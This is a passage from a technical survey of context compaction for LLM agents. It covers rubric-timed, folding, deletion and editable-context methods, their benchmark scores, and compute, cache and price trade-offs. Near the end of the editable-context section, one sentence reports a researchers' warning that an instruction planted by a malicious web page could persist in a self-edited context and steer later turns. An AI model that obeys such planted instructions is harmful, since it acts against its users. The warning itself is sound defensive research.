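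The benefit of training summaries also depends on the task. SuffiCE's runs on SciWorld averaged less than one compaction. With Qwen2.5-7B, keeping only the latest turn scored 81.2%, while summaries trained on the final result scored 81.5%. SuffiCE scored 85.1%, which shows that better summaries can help even there, but these tasks provide little evidence about runs with many compactions. On GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, training with summaries and only the final reward did worse than training without compaction.

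The groups usually trained their comparison models on the same tasks as their own methods, which makes these comparisons fairer than ones with published scores. *ContextPilot* (2026) is a partial exception, because it retrained SUPO on the same 1,000 examples as its own method but used ReSum without training. Some test sets are also small. Self-Credit's BrowseComp-Plus test has 83 questions, so its lead of 8.5 points over SUPO with Qwen3-8B amounts to about seven questions, though the lead is an average over three runs. RECAP's lead on BrowseComp-Plus is about as large as the variation between its evaluation runs, but its lead on SWE-bench Verified is clearer.

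The effect of model size is uncertain. SuffiCE improved the 7-billion-parameter model less than the 4-billion one, but the larger model also had less room to improve on ALFWorld. Self-Credit's lead over SUPO was slightly larger at 32 billion parameters than at 8 billion. A model can also be too weak to benefit. In a case study of a 4-billion-parameter model, *ACM* (2026) found that context management has a measurable effect only when the agent can sustain long runs on hard tasks.

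None of the published tests covered here applies these added signals to a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Larger systems, such as GLM-5.2 (750 billion parameters, trained with CompactionRL) and Composer 2 (about a trillion), rely on the final reward to train their summaries. Models this large probably write usable summaries from the start, so they may need the extra signal less.

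## Letting the model decide when and what to compress

CompactionRL and most of the other methods in the previous section train a model to write better summaries, but the harness still controls when it writes them. Model-driven compaction leaves the timing to the model, which can judge from its context whether a derivation is half finished or a search has just succeeded. Some designs let the model decide only whether to compress its whole history, while others let it edit any part of its context.

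### A yes-or-no decision at intervals

SelfCompact, by Li and colleagues, gives the model the least freedom and needs no training. At regular intervals, the harness adds a rubric to the context, a short list of yes-or-no questions about the state of the work. The model must support each answer with evidence, and an unsupported answer counts as no. A fixed rule then turns the answers into a decision.

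In mathematics, the questions come after every 16,384 tokens. They cover whether the model has reached a specific final answer (A), whether its last two rounds added nothing new (S, for stuck), and whether it can write down the exact next step (N). The rule is

compress if A, or if both S and N

In web search, the questions cover whether the agent has just finished a unit of work (U), whether three to five quoted facts would be enough to continue from (F), whether it has made progress since the last summary (P), and whether its recent searches have stopped finding anything new (S). The rule is

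compress if U, F and P, but not S

The two rules treat a stuck model in opposite ways. In mathematics, the rule calls for compression when the model is stuck but knows its next step. A stuck search agent instead keeps its full history, which may contain failed queries that it should avoid repeating. To compress, the same model writes a summary while it can still attend to its full context, then restarts from the question and the summary.

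Li and colleagues tested seven open-weight models. The table shows each model's average accuracy over three benchmarks. The fixed-interval summaries came every 16,384 tokens in mathematics and at 30% of the context window in search.

| Model | Task | No compaction | Fixed-interval summaries | SelfCompact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | 38.7 | 41.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mathematics | 50.6 | 54.9 | 56.4 |
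| Qwen3.5-4B | Mathematics | 21.9 | 30.7 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Mathematics | 32.5 | 40.1 | 47.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Search | 36.6 | 41.5 | 46.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Search | 54.6 | 59.3 | 63.9 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Search | 48.9 | 54.7 | 59.2 |

SelfCompact's largest gain in mathematics was 18.1 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on a February 2026 competition. Most of it probably comes from extra reasoning, because the run without compaction stopped at about 16,000 tokens, while SelfCompact averaged 93,000 across the three benchmarks. The model was also prompted to check or improve its previous attempt after each summary. With fixed-interval summaries and about the same number of tokens, the model scored 7.4 points lower than with SelfCompact. That gap is a better estimate of how much the timing contributed.

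A badly timed summary can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Li and colleagues tracked Qwen3-4B's answers on one benchmark through twelve fixed-interval summaries. Answers changed from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times, so 40.4% of the changes were harmful. They also simulated an oracle, a policy that uses the answer key to skip a summary whenever the current answer is correct. It scored 52.9%, compared with 41.4% for summarising every time and 45.5% for SelfCompact. No real system could match the oracle through better timing alone, because the oracle also knows which answers are correct.

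In search, SelfCompact scored 5.3 to 9.2 points higher than no compaction on BrowseComp-Plus, and its gains were larger on the other two benchmarks. Fixed-interval summaries did no better on average than keeping only the last three turns, which suggests that a summary written at the wrong moment helps little. The rubric was also necessary. Without it, GLM-4.7-Flash could summarise at any point, and its average fell from 46.4% to 41.0%, about the same as with fixed intervals. Removing the rubric lowered Qwen3-4B's mathematics score by 4.6 points.

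In one search task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to name the band formed by a musician who had attended art college, worked in a boutique and played in a rock group that had sold more than 100 million records. With fixed-interval summaries, the model compacted its context four times. Each summary repeated the same list of rejected musicians, and the model kept returning to them and wrongly answered Wings. With SelfCompact, it searched just as aimlessly for 40 turns, then wrote one summary that kept the clues and dropped the names. It soon tried David Coverdale and correctly answered Whitesnake.

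It is unclear how often the rubric determined when compaction happened in the search tasks. According to the paper's appendix, the rubric could trigger at most one summary per question, and only above 40,000 tokens, while the harness forced compaction at 30% of the window. For GLM-4.7-Flash, 30% is 38,400 tokens, so the forced compaction should always have come first. Yet MiniMax-M2.5 compacted at 118,600 tokens in the Whitesnake example, twice its forced threshold. These descriptions can't all apply to the same runs. The mathematics results don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that the rubric helps.

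### Folding finished subtasks

*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent mark where the work to be compressed starts and ends. The agent calls a "branch" tool with a description of a subtask, works on it, and then calls "return" with a message about the outcome. The harness deletes everything between the two calls and keeps the message. Unlike an ordinary sub-agent, the branch starts with the whole main context, so the agent doesn't have to repeat information, and the cached entries from before the branch remain valid. A branch can't open further branches.

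Rewarding only the final result didn't teach the agent to use these tools well. It did token-heavy work in the main context, or finished a subtask and carried on in the same branch. The researchers' training method, FoldGRPO, therefore adds three penalties to GRPO:

- −1 for tokens in the main context once it exceeds half its limit, except in turns that open a branch
- −0.2 for tokens in a branch that strays from its subtask, as judged by GPT-5-nano
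- −1 for tokens in a failed tool call

Sun and colleagues also trained the same model, Seed-OSS-36B, as an agent that summarises when its context is full. The summarising and folding agents both had a limit of 32,768 tokens, with up to ten summaries or branches.

| Agent | Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, up to 327,000 tokens | GRPO | 54.0 | 57.4 |
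| Summaries at the limit | None | 38.6 | 48.8 |
| Summaries at the limit | GRPO | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| Folding | None | 42.0 | 49.2 |
| Folding | GRPO | 56.7 | 56.4 |
| Folding | FoldGRPO | 62.0 | 58.0 |

With identical training, folding scored 4.0 points higher than summaries on BrowseComp-Plus (six of the 150 test questions) and 1.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified. The penalties added another 5.3 and 1.6 points. More than half of the full method's lead over the summarising agent therefore comes from the penalties, which weren't used to train that agent.

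*AgentFold* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) has the model decide at every step how far back to compress. Along with its next tool call, the model specifies a range of steps and writes a summary to replace them. The range always ends with the latest completed step. It can cover that step alone, for example to record a promising candidate found in step 5. If the candidate fails after four more steps of checking, the model can replace steps 5 to 9 with one sentence saying so. The model therefore controls the level of detail, but it can't postpone compression or bring back the original text.

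Ye and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on example runs, without reinforcement learning. It scored 36.2% on BrowseComp, and its context held only about 7,000 tokens after 100 turns.

### Deleting, hiding and restoring text

*The Pensieve Paradigm* describes StateLM, a set of models that Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained to delete any earlier message. A StateLM model searches a long document, reads part of it, writes what it needs in an external notebook, and then deletes the part it has read, leaving a short placeholder in the context. It can reopen its notes later and check how much space and how many turns it has left.

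The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on runs by Claude Opus 4.1, keeping only runs that reached the right answer and deleted text promptly. On BrowseComp-Plus, the 14-billion-parameter StateLM scored 51.3% and the ordinary model 5.5%. This gap greatly overstates the value of deletion, because the ordinary model had no search tools and the material averaged 552,000 tokens, more than four times the size of its context window. On NovelQA, a set of questions about whole novels, StateLM scored 84.2% and the ordinary model 77.9%.

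*Sculptor* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives a model tools to split its context into fragments, summarise or fold a fragment, restore the original and search for exact words. The tools hide text instead of deleting it, so every change is reversible. The researchers first gave them to Claude Sonnet 4 with only general instructions. In one test, the values of 46 keys change repeatedly, and the model must then report the latest value of each. Folding the outdated values would have left a short list, but 90.7% of the model's tool calls were searches, and it used up its 20 calls without filtering out the old values.

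The researchers then wrote instructions for each benchmark. For this one, they told the model to split and fold the text before doing anything else. With the tools and these instructions, the model averaged 89.9%, compared with 84.0% without the tools. On questions that connect several scattered facts, its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 94.0%. DeepSeek-V3 gained 8 points on those questions but gained nothing on the test with changing values.

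### NVIDIA's comparison of four models

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) compares harness-driven and model-driven compaction in NOOA, NVIDIA's open-source harness. In the harness-driven version, the harness summarises the history when it reaches 80% of the context budget, keeping the original instructions and the ten most recent events word for word. In the model-driven version, the model can replace any range of events with its own summary at any time. The harness archives the originals, and the model can retrieve them by number. The model also sees a gauge of how full its context is, is told to consider compacting only once the gauge reaches 85%, and gets a warning near the limit.

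The researchers tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 with budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. OfficeQA Pro v2 has 90 questions about US federal finances, which the agent answers from a large collection of documents. MLE-bench Lite has 22 machine-learning competitions.

At 32,000 tokens, model-driven compaction raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on OfficeQA from 21% to 56%. Kimi K3's score at the same budget rose only from 41% to 43%, or about two questions, though it read 41% fewer input tokens in total. Kimi K3 scored almost twice as high as GPT-6.1 Sol with the harness-driven baseline, so that baseline suited GPT-6.1 Sol unusually badly. The rule about recent events may be a cause, because ten events that include long documents can take up much of a 32,000-token budget. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved less than GPT-6.1 Sol, and Opus 5.5 did worse with model-driven compaction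 at small budgets. The strategies' scores converged as the budget grew. On MLE-bench Lite, they differed slightly, and only at the smallest budgets.

The models used the same tools very differently. GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro compacted in 42–53% of tasks, while Opus 5.5 did so in 4%. A typical compaction by GPT-6.1 Sol shrank the next request by a factor of 3.7, compared with 1.5 to 2.1 for the others. GPT-6.1 Sol also went back to the archive most often, after 19% of its compactions, so some of what it removed turned out to be necessary. When the warning appeared at a budget of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 usually gave its final answer instead of making room to continue.

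The 4% figure is weaker evidence about Opus 5.5's ability than it seems, because it depends on the timing instruction. When the researchers removed the instruction to wait until 85%, Opus 5.5 compacted regularly, and with a budget of 128,000 tokens it typically first compacted at 16% full. At the same budget, Kimi K3's first compaction moved from 84% to 29%, and at a budget of 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro's moved from 83% to 40%.

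Devoto and colleagues call this early compaction "context anxiety". At budgets of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 8 points below the harness-driven baseline without the instruction. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5 showed no comparable loss. The researchers suggest that Kimi K3 learned to save tokens because its training penalised overlong runs. They suspect that GPT-6.1 Sol had practised managing its context, since OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an experimental mode for this. They have no direct evidence about how OpenAI trained it.

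With 90 questions and 22 competitions, differences of a few points may be chance, but GPT-6.1 Sol's gain at 32,000 tokens is much too large to be explained that way. A small budget is an imperfect substitute for a long task. When a request exceeded the budget, the harness deleted the oldest events and tried again, which may have affected the scores.

### The context as an editable file

*Context Language Models* removes the remaining restrictions. Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) copy the model's context into a file and tell the model where it is. The model can edit this file with ordinary command-line tools, and its next turn starts from the edited version. An ordinary language model f only adds text to its context c:

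cₜ₊₁ = cₜ + f(cₜ)

Here the plus sign means joining the new text to the end of the old. A Context Language Model (CLM) can produce an entirely new context:

cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ)

If the model makes no edits, the harness adds new text to the end. Existing models can edit their context without being trained to do so, and they devised methods nobody had specified. On one mathematics problem, a model kept a scoreboard of its sub-agents and changed individual entries 163 times, which held its context at 6,000 to 8,000 tokens. On a search question, another model wrote a function for shortening old results and used it 37 times.

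Shao and colleagues built ContextBench to test context management separately from reasoning and knowledge. Two of its four tasks, KV Store and Log Triage, supplied the KV and Log questions in the GrepMem experiments. The other two are Needle Retention, where the model has to keep a few marked lines word for word and delete the filler around them, and Sudoku Sketchpad, where it has to update a 16-by-16 board after each move.

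Each piece of input enters the context directly, so a harness can't store it elsewhere first. Everything the model must keep fits into half the available space, so failures come from poor context management, not a lack of room. With GPT-5.4 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, none of the existing methods was perfect. Summaries left out details or added false ones, and ordinary coding tools could save a batch of entries to disk but couldn't remove it from the context.

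The Sudoku task favours CLMs because they can change one cell in place, while most other methods have to write out the whole board again. A searchable record may be enough for the KV and Log questions, since GrepMem answered nearly all of them correctly without being able to edit its context freely.

Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.4% on BrowseComp-Plus as a CLM with a 32,000-token limit, about 6 points more than with summaries modelled on Codex's (a relative gain of 11.4%). It also used 21.5% fewer computing operations, counting the extra prefill after edits. The CLM had a small advantage because its editing turns didn't count towards the limit of 100 turns.

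As in NVIDIA's experiments, accuracy improved only when the token limit was tight. On a set of software tasks lasting up to 12 hours, the same model scored 44.6 as a CLM and 42.3 with summaries when the limit was 32,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 47.3 as a CLM and 47.8 with summaries, although the CLM still needed 36% less computation.

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B as a CLM with a version of GRPO. A reward for short contexts could encourage the model to delete useful text, or to make edits that force it to prefill most of its context again. They therefore reward low computing cost, and only among attempts that succeed. If attempt i costs cᵢ operations and the successful attempts in its group cost m on average, its efficiency advantage is

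Eᵢ = (m − cᵢ) / m

The program limits this value to between −1 and 1 and sets it to zero for failed attempts, however few resources they use. It then adds a quarter of the value to the usual advantage for the tokens that manage the context. Suppose three attempts succeed, using 1, 1.5 and 2 units of resources. Their efficiency advantages are 0.33, 0 and −0.33, so training favours the one that used the least.

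The researchers trained the same model with a summary harness on the same research tasks. The table shows its accuracy on all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions and the computation per question in petaFLOPs (10¹⁵ operations).

| Method | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training | Computation before | Computation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary harness | 34.7 | 42.1 | 4.01 | 2.19 |
| CLM | 28.8 | 42.5 | 1.52 | 1.34 |

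After training, the CLM led by 0.4 points, which is about three questions, and needed 38.8% fewer operations. Complete freedom to edit therefore brought no measurable gain in accuracy over well-trained summaries. The comparison of computation isn't perfectly equal, because only the CLM's training included the efficiency reward. But the CLM needed 62% fewer operations before any training, so the reward can't explain most of the difference.

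Shao and colleagues warn that when a model can edit its own context, an instruction planted by a malicious web page, or written by the model itself, could persist there and affect later turns.

### Guidance or training

Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude from SelfCompact that a harness can get a model to compress at good times with a short rubric. Liu and colleagues conclude that small models need deliberate training to manage their context. Both can be right, because deciding when to compress and carrying out the edits are different skills.

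Capable models readily follow instructions about timing. NVIDIA's instruction to wait until 85% delayed compaction in three of the four models. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its behaviour when a short instruction told it to compact at a certain length, to compact only between questions, or to save a copy first. Written guidance can also improve accuracy. Claude Fable 5.1 studied Qwen3.6-27B's attempts at the KV Store task and repeatedly rewrote Qwen's instructions, which raised its accuracy on new examples from 38.3% to 74.2% without changing its weights.

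Small models have trouble making the edits. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3 models all of StateLM's tools and a detailed description of the procedure, but didn't train them to use the tools. The 14-billion-parameter model correctly answered at most 30% of questions about long documents, often because it let its context overflow, and the smaller ones did worse. The much larger Qwen3-235B, also without this training, scored 80.7% on NovelQA and 55.3% on BrowseComp-Plus, close to or above the trained 14-billion-parameter StateLM. Training can therefore make up for small models' weaker general ability. It can also teach an unusual output format, such as AgentFold's multi-part responses, which Ye and colleagues found that even advanced models couldn't reliably produce from a prompt.

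A disadvantage of guidance is that somebody must already know the right policy for the task. SelfCompact needs different rubrics for mathematics and search, and Sculptor's instructions were specific to each benchmark. An instruction can also have too strong an effect, as when the 85% rule almost stopped Opus 5.5 from compacting.

A model can learn a policy through reinforcement learning without such instructions, but the training may not help on every task. Li, Xu and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model to use Sculptor's tools, and its score on the test with changing values rose from 22.5% to 99.4%. On two broader benchmarks, LongBench v2 and FRAMES, the trained model scored within 1.5 points of the original.

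Once a model has trained with compaction, it seems to matter less whether the model or the harness chooses when to compact. The CLM's lead over an equally trained summary harness was negligible, and Context-Folding's lead was only a few points before its extra penalties were added. InftyThink+, which learned its own timing, also lost little accuracy when it had to summarise at fixed intervals. A trained model can probably adapt to a fixed schedule by writing summaries that preserve unfinished work. SelfCompact's rubric may have helped as much as it did because an untrained model can't adapt this way.

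Current models also depend on the harness to track how full their context is. When Shao and colleagues asked three models to estimate the length of their prompts, their estimates were unreliable for long prompts, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to be too low. A token count placed partway through the prompt improved the estimates considerably. The CLM harness therefore sends a reminder shortly before the context limit, and NOOA displays a gauge of context use.

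The most direct test would compare a rubric against trained timing in the same model, using the same tools and summary prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues suggest using reinforcement learning to teach a model the rubric's decisions, but they haven't tried it.

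## Computing cost and memory use

A method that shortens a model's context can lower one cost and raise another. Papers often mix up five measures:

- Peak cache is the largest size the KV cache reaches during a run. It sets how much memory a chip must have free for one request.
- Cache held over time is the size of the cache, added up over every token the model generates. It shows how much of a shared chip a request takes up, and for how long.
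- Attention operations are the comparisons between each token and the tokens before it.
- Prefill after an edit is the text a model has to read again because something before it changed.
- Price per task is what a user pays for all the calls a task needs, including any that the compression adds.

Peak cache and cache use over time can give different results. After reinforcement learning, the Qwen3-8B version of MEMENTO had almost the same peak cache on GPQA Diamond as the unmodified model (1.24 GB against 1.23 GB), but Kontonis and colleagues report that it held 39% more cache over time, presumably because its answers were longer. It used over a fifth less cache on both measures than the control model, which learned from the same traces without compression.

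### One trace, four ways

A typical trace in OpenMementos has about nine blocks of 1,150 tokens, each with a 194-token summary. The following comparison excludes the prompt.

With full attention, the model writes 9 × 1,150 = 10,350 tokens, and the cache holds all of them at the end. Each attention head compares L² / 2 pairs of tokens, which is about 54 million for L = 10,350.

With in-place masking, the model also writes the summaries, so each block adds 1,344 tokens. When block k begins, the cache holds k − 1 earlier summaries. The number of pairs for that block is

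1,344 × 194 × (k − 1) + 1,344² / 2

Over nine blocks, this comes to 17.5 million. The cache is largest at the end of the last summary, when it holds 8 × 194 + 1,344 = 2,896 tokens. For Qwen3-8B, which needs 147,456 bytes of cache per token, the peak falls from 1.53 GB to 0.43 GB.

A restart method writes the same text but discards the cache after each summary, so the model must prefill any text it carries over. If the summaries accumulate, the model prefills 194 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 6,984 tokens over the eight restarts, which adds 3.8 million pairs. With prefix caching, it prefills only the newest summary each time, because each new context begins with the same summaries as the one before. This takes 1,552 tokens in total and adds 1.2 million pairs. If the model instead rewrites a single 194-token summary, it also prefills 1,552 tokens, but its context never exceeds 1,538 tokens.

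| Method | Tokens written | Peak tokens in cache | Tokens prefilled | Pairs, including prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 10,350 | 10,350 | 0 | 53.6 million |
| In-place masking | 12,096 | 2,896 | 0 | 17.5 million |
| Restart, summaries accumulate, no prefix caching | 12,096 | 2,896 | 6,984 | 21.4 million |
| Restart, one rewritten summary | 12,096 | 1,538 | 1,552 | 10.4 million |

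The last row is too favourable, because one 194-token summary can hardly hold as much as nine summaries of that size. With a rewritten summary of 1,000 tokens, about the size InftyThink+ uses, the total would be 42 million pairs. InftyThink+ avoids most of this computation by reasoning for several thousand tokens between summaries.

While a model is only decoding, it compares each new token with everything in the cache, so the cache size summed over decoding steps equals the number of attention operations. The two measures differ when a method adds prefill, which makes many comparisons in parallel and so occupies the chip only briefly.

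Fewer pairs don't always mean less computation, because each token also needs a fixed number of operations in the model's other layers. For Qwen3.6-27B, Shao and colleagues calculate 48.7 billion of these operations per token and about 393,000 operations per pair. At these rates, masking would increase the example trace's total from 525 trillion operations with full attention to 596 trillion, because the summaries add 1,746 tokens. Qwen3.6-27B is an extreme case, since only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. Even so, masking mainly saves memory at this length, though it can also speed up decoding.

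### Edits in the middle of a prompt

After a restart, the model has only a short context to process. Editing an agent's existing history can take more computation, because thousands of unchanged tokens may follow the edit. Suppose the harness replaces B with a shorter B′ in a prompt made of parts A, B and C. Prefix caching covers only A, because the old entries for C depend on B and on C's old position. The model therefore has to prefill both B′ and C.

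Shao and colleagues account for this with a measure they call prefix-reuse FLOPs, or prefix-reuse operations. It counts everything a server with ordinary prefix caching has to compute over a whole run. For a turn with a prompt of P tokens, of which the first R are reusable, and a reply of G tokens, the count is

C_token × (P − R + G) + C_pair × [(P² − R²) / 2 + G × P + G² / 2]

C_token is the fixed amount of computation per token, and C_pair is the amount per pair. The reply counts as new text again in the next prompt because the server has to prefill it. The table applies the formula to Qwen3.6-27B with a prompt of 20,000 tokens and a reply of 500.

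| Change since the last turn | Reusable tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| New text at the end | 18,000 | 141 trillion |
| Edit in the middle | 10,000 | 574 trillion |
| Edit at the start | 0 | 1,081 trillion |

An edit at the start takes 7.7 times as much computation as adding text at the end, even though a simple token count would be the same for all three turns.

### Suffix cache reuse

A server can avoid much of this prefill by keeping C's old cache entries, which Shao and colleagues call suffix cache reuse. Their software compares each new prompt with the previous one and finds the stretches of text that are unchanged. It keeps the cache entries for up to six of these stretches, starting with the longest, and adjusts their keys to the new positions. The model then prefills only the remaining text.

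On BrowseComp-Plus, this reduced the server's computation for Qwen3.6-27B by 35% and left accuracy about the same. Only part of the saving comes from the model's own edits. Suffix reuse covered an extra 7.8% of all prompt tokens, but 5.3 of those percentage points came from chat software removing the model's reasoning from earlier turns, which also breaks the cache. Ordinary chat services that remove reasoning could therefore benefit too, and an agent whose harness keeps it would probably save less than 35%.

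Devoto and colleagues built a similar prototype for NVIDIA's harness, and it reduced prefill by 4–15% per request with no measurable change in accuracy. The largest saving was on OfficeQA Pro, where about 10,000 unchanged tokens, or 60% of the prompt, typically followed an edit. They tested only one model and did not measure the effect on waiting time or price.

The method is an approximation because C's entries still reflect the deleted text, which can cause errors. In *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), researchers changed one field in a prompt and refreshed only that field's cache entries. The change did not affect the model's answer when it answered without reasoning, because later entries already held conclusions drawn from the old value. Adding a correction at the end of the prompt or letting the model reason before answering fixed this. Another option is to recompute part of C.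 In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts* (2026), the user sets the fraction of the remaining text to refresh, and the software picks the passages most relevant to the next query.

Suffix reuse also makes it harder to share cache entries between users. *Cache Engineering for Agents* points out that the same text can then have different entries depending on earlier edits, so a server has to track those edits before it reuses anything. Shao and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping moved entries private to each session.

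### When compaction lowers the bill

Li and colleagues calculate the price of a question under SelfCompact as

cost = (p_cache × N_prompt + p_out × N_out) / 1,000,000

N_prompt is the number of prompt tokens summed over every call, including the rubric questions and summaries, and N_out is the number of output tokens. Both prices are in dollars per million tokens. The formula charges all input at the cached rate, although providers charge more the first time they process a token. This slightly favours compaction, which raised the share of first-time tokens from about 5% to 8%. With separate rates, compaction cut GLM-4.7-Flash's cost per BrowseComp question from $0.18 to $0.15, compared with $0.14 to $0.10 under the simple formula.

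Li and colleagues also give a rule of thumb that compaction is worthwhile when the history is more than ten times as long as the summary. They don't derive this figure, but it matches the price ratio for two of their three agents, where fresh input costs ten times as much as cached input. At those prices, reading a new summary of 1,000 tokens costs as much as rereading a cached history of 10,000.

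This rule leaves out both the cost of writing the summary and the savings on later calls. MiniMax-M2.5's prices are $0.03 per million tokens for cached input, $0.30 for fresh input and $1.20 for output. Let L be the length of the history, ℓ the length of the summary and n the number of calls still to come. The summariser reads the cached history once and writes the summary, and the next call reads the summary as fresh input. Compaction then pays when

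L / ℓ > 1 + 50 / (n − 1)

Compaction takes seven further calls to save as much computation as it used if the history is ten times as long as its summary, and 27 if it is three times as long. Li and colleagues' search histories were 20 to 80 times as long as their summaries, so compaction reached that point within two to four calls.

Deleting text from the middle of a history has a different break-even point. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, compare what the deletion saves on later requests with what it costs to read the following text again. If c is the price of cached input relative to fresh input, deleting B tokens that have S unchanged tokens after them pays when

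n × c × B > (1 − c) × S

For example, if cached tokens cost a tenth as much as fresh ones (c = 0.1), deleting 1,000 tokens with 5,000 after them saves the equivalent of 100 fresh tokens per request. Reading the 5,000 tokens again costs an extra 4,500, so the deletion breaks even after 45 requests. In the price lists Yang and colleagues cite, c ranges from 0.025 to 0.1. Edits take longer to pay off when cached input is cheaper.

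Several methods were tested on 201 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rolling masking keeps the ten latest tool results and hides one more old result at every step. Break-even masking hides old results in a batch, and only when the inequality holds. The table shows the change in cost relative to leaving the history unchanged.

| Method | Cached input price | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3-Coder | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
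| Rolling masking | 10% of fresh | +116% | +87% | +76% |
| Rolling masking | Same as fresh | −19% | −25% | −24% |
| Break-even masking | 10% of fresh | +3% | +2% | +7% |
| Break-even masking | Same as fresh | −26% | −21% | −21% |
| Summaries | 10% of fresh | +22% | +28% | −19% |
| Summaries | Same as fresh | −14% | +3% | −53% |

Rolling masking is so expensive with a cache discount partly because it breaks the cache at every step. Yang and colleagues recalculated the cost of the unmasked runs as if break-even masking had shortened their prompts without changing the agent's actions. By this estimate, masking would have saved money for Qwen3.6-27B, but in real runs the agent reread hidden results. In SWE-agent, another harness, break-even masking lengthened runs from 92 to 116 steps and made them 9.6% more expensive.

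None of the 33 tested combinations of method, model and harness was cheaper than leaving the context unchanged across the whole range of current prices. This result is more negative than most papers on compaction would suggest, though it comes from open models with reasoning switched off. Long runs are more promising. GLM-4.7-Flash averaged 171 steps, and break-even masking made it 12.7% cheaper when cached tokens cost 10% of the normal input price. CliffCompaction's larger savings also came from runs in which cache reads made up most of the cost.

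In *Beyond Token Savings*, Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between tokens and price in nearly 35,000 runs. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on SWE-bench Verified, clearing old tool results at a threshold used about as many tokens as clearing them after every step. But clearing at a threshold cut the input bill by 29% relative to keeping the full history, while clearing after every step cut it by only 5%. On Terminal-Bench, methods that used about a third of the tokens took 1.2 to 1.8 times as long, partly because agents made more calls and had to wait for summaries.

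Comparing price per attempted task can also miss a benefit of compaction. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested small models with a 56,320-token window. Compaction left total token use unchanged and increased model time by 14%, because agents kept working on tasks they would otherwise have abandoned, but the cost per solved task was 13% lower.

### Serving and training MEMENTO

A company that runs its own models cares more about how many requests a chip can handle. Kontonis and colleagues sent 240 requests at once to Qwen3-8B on a single B200 chip with 192 GB of memory. MEMENTO generated 4,290 tokens per second, compared with 2,447 for the ordinary model, whose speed stopped rising once its cache had filled the memory. MEMENTO finished the batch in 693 seconds instead of 1,096, which is 1.58 times as fast. Its token rate was 1.75 times as high, which suggests that it wrote about a tenth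 more text. With few requests, memory would not be the bottleneck and the gain would probably be much smaller, as it was for CoMem.

The server needs the modified vLLM to reach this speed. The modified version removes finished blocks from the cache and keeps a table that maps each token's position in the text to its new place in memory. The patch changes only vLLM's Python code, but prefix caching has to stay off, so the server must prefill a long set of shared instructions again for every request. The speed test used short mathematics problems, so its results don't reflect this extra work.

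Training requires extra computation, but a provider does it only once and can spread it over many users. Kontonis and colleagues used 32 B200 GPUs for the two supervised stages. Reinforcement learning for Qwen3-8B ran on 24 chips for 350 steps. Each step used 240 problems with eight attempts at each, for a total of 672,000 answers of up to about 31,700 tokens each.

The table compares how much computing and memory each approach uses. A closed model is one that developers can use only through an API, so they can't retrain it or edit its cache.

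| Approach and example | Peak cache | Prefill after compression | Other running costs | Training cost | Works with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate summariser: Pi, SumOne | Up to the threshold | Summary and recent messages | A call that reads the history | None for Pi; a 2-billion-parameter model for SumOne | Yes |
| Searchable log: GrepMem | Up to the threshold | Summary | Search calls and their results | Optional, but improves searching | Yes |
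| Deletion by rule: CliffCompaction | Up to the threshold | Shortened history and recent messages | Repeated tool calls | None | Yes |
| Sub-agents | Lower in the main context | A new context for each sub-agent | Repeated instructions | None | Yes |
| Trained restart: InftyThink+ | Low | Latest summary | Writing summaries | Supervised examples and reinforcement learning | No |
| In-place masking: MEMENTO | Low, but grows with each summary | None | Writing summaries; no prefix caching | Two supervised stages; reinforcement learning optional | No |
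| Gist tokens: LightThinker | Very low | None | Modified serving software | Supervised training | No |
| Cache pruning: R-KV | Fixed limit | None | Scoring cache entries | None | No |
| Model-timed summaries: SelfCompact | Varies with the model's timing | Summary | Rubric questions and summaries | None | Yes |
| Editable context: Context Language Models | Up to the context limit | Everything after the edit, or less with suffix reuse | Editing turns | Optional reinforcement learning | Yes, but without suffix reuse or training |

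## What compression loses or distorts

A compressed history can mislead an agent by leaving out something it needs. It can also keep a claim but change its status, for example by turning a guess into a conclusion. Several studies from 2026 measure these errors by compressing a history partway through a task and observing what the agent does next.

### Compaction in the middle of a successful run

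For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) selected 200 tasks that an agent solved in three out of three runs: 79 web-search questions, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks from an internal benchmark. They cut one successful run of each task at 25%, 50% or 75% of its length and had a model compact the history up to that point. The same agent then continued from the summary three times per task, with its files as they were at the cut and only as many actions as the original run had left.

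The researchers wanted to compare the content of the summaries, not their length, so each model had to revise its summary until it was close to 10% as long as the history. The task and system instructions stayed in the context word for word and didn't count towards the 10%.

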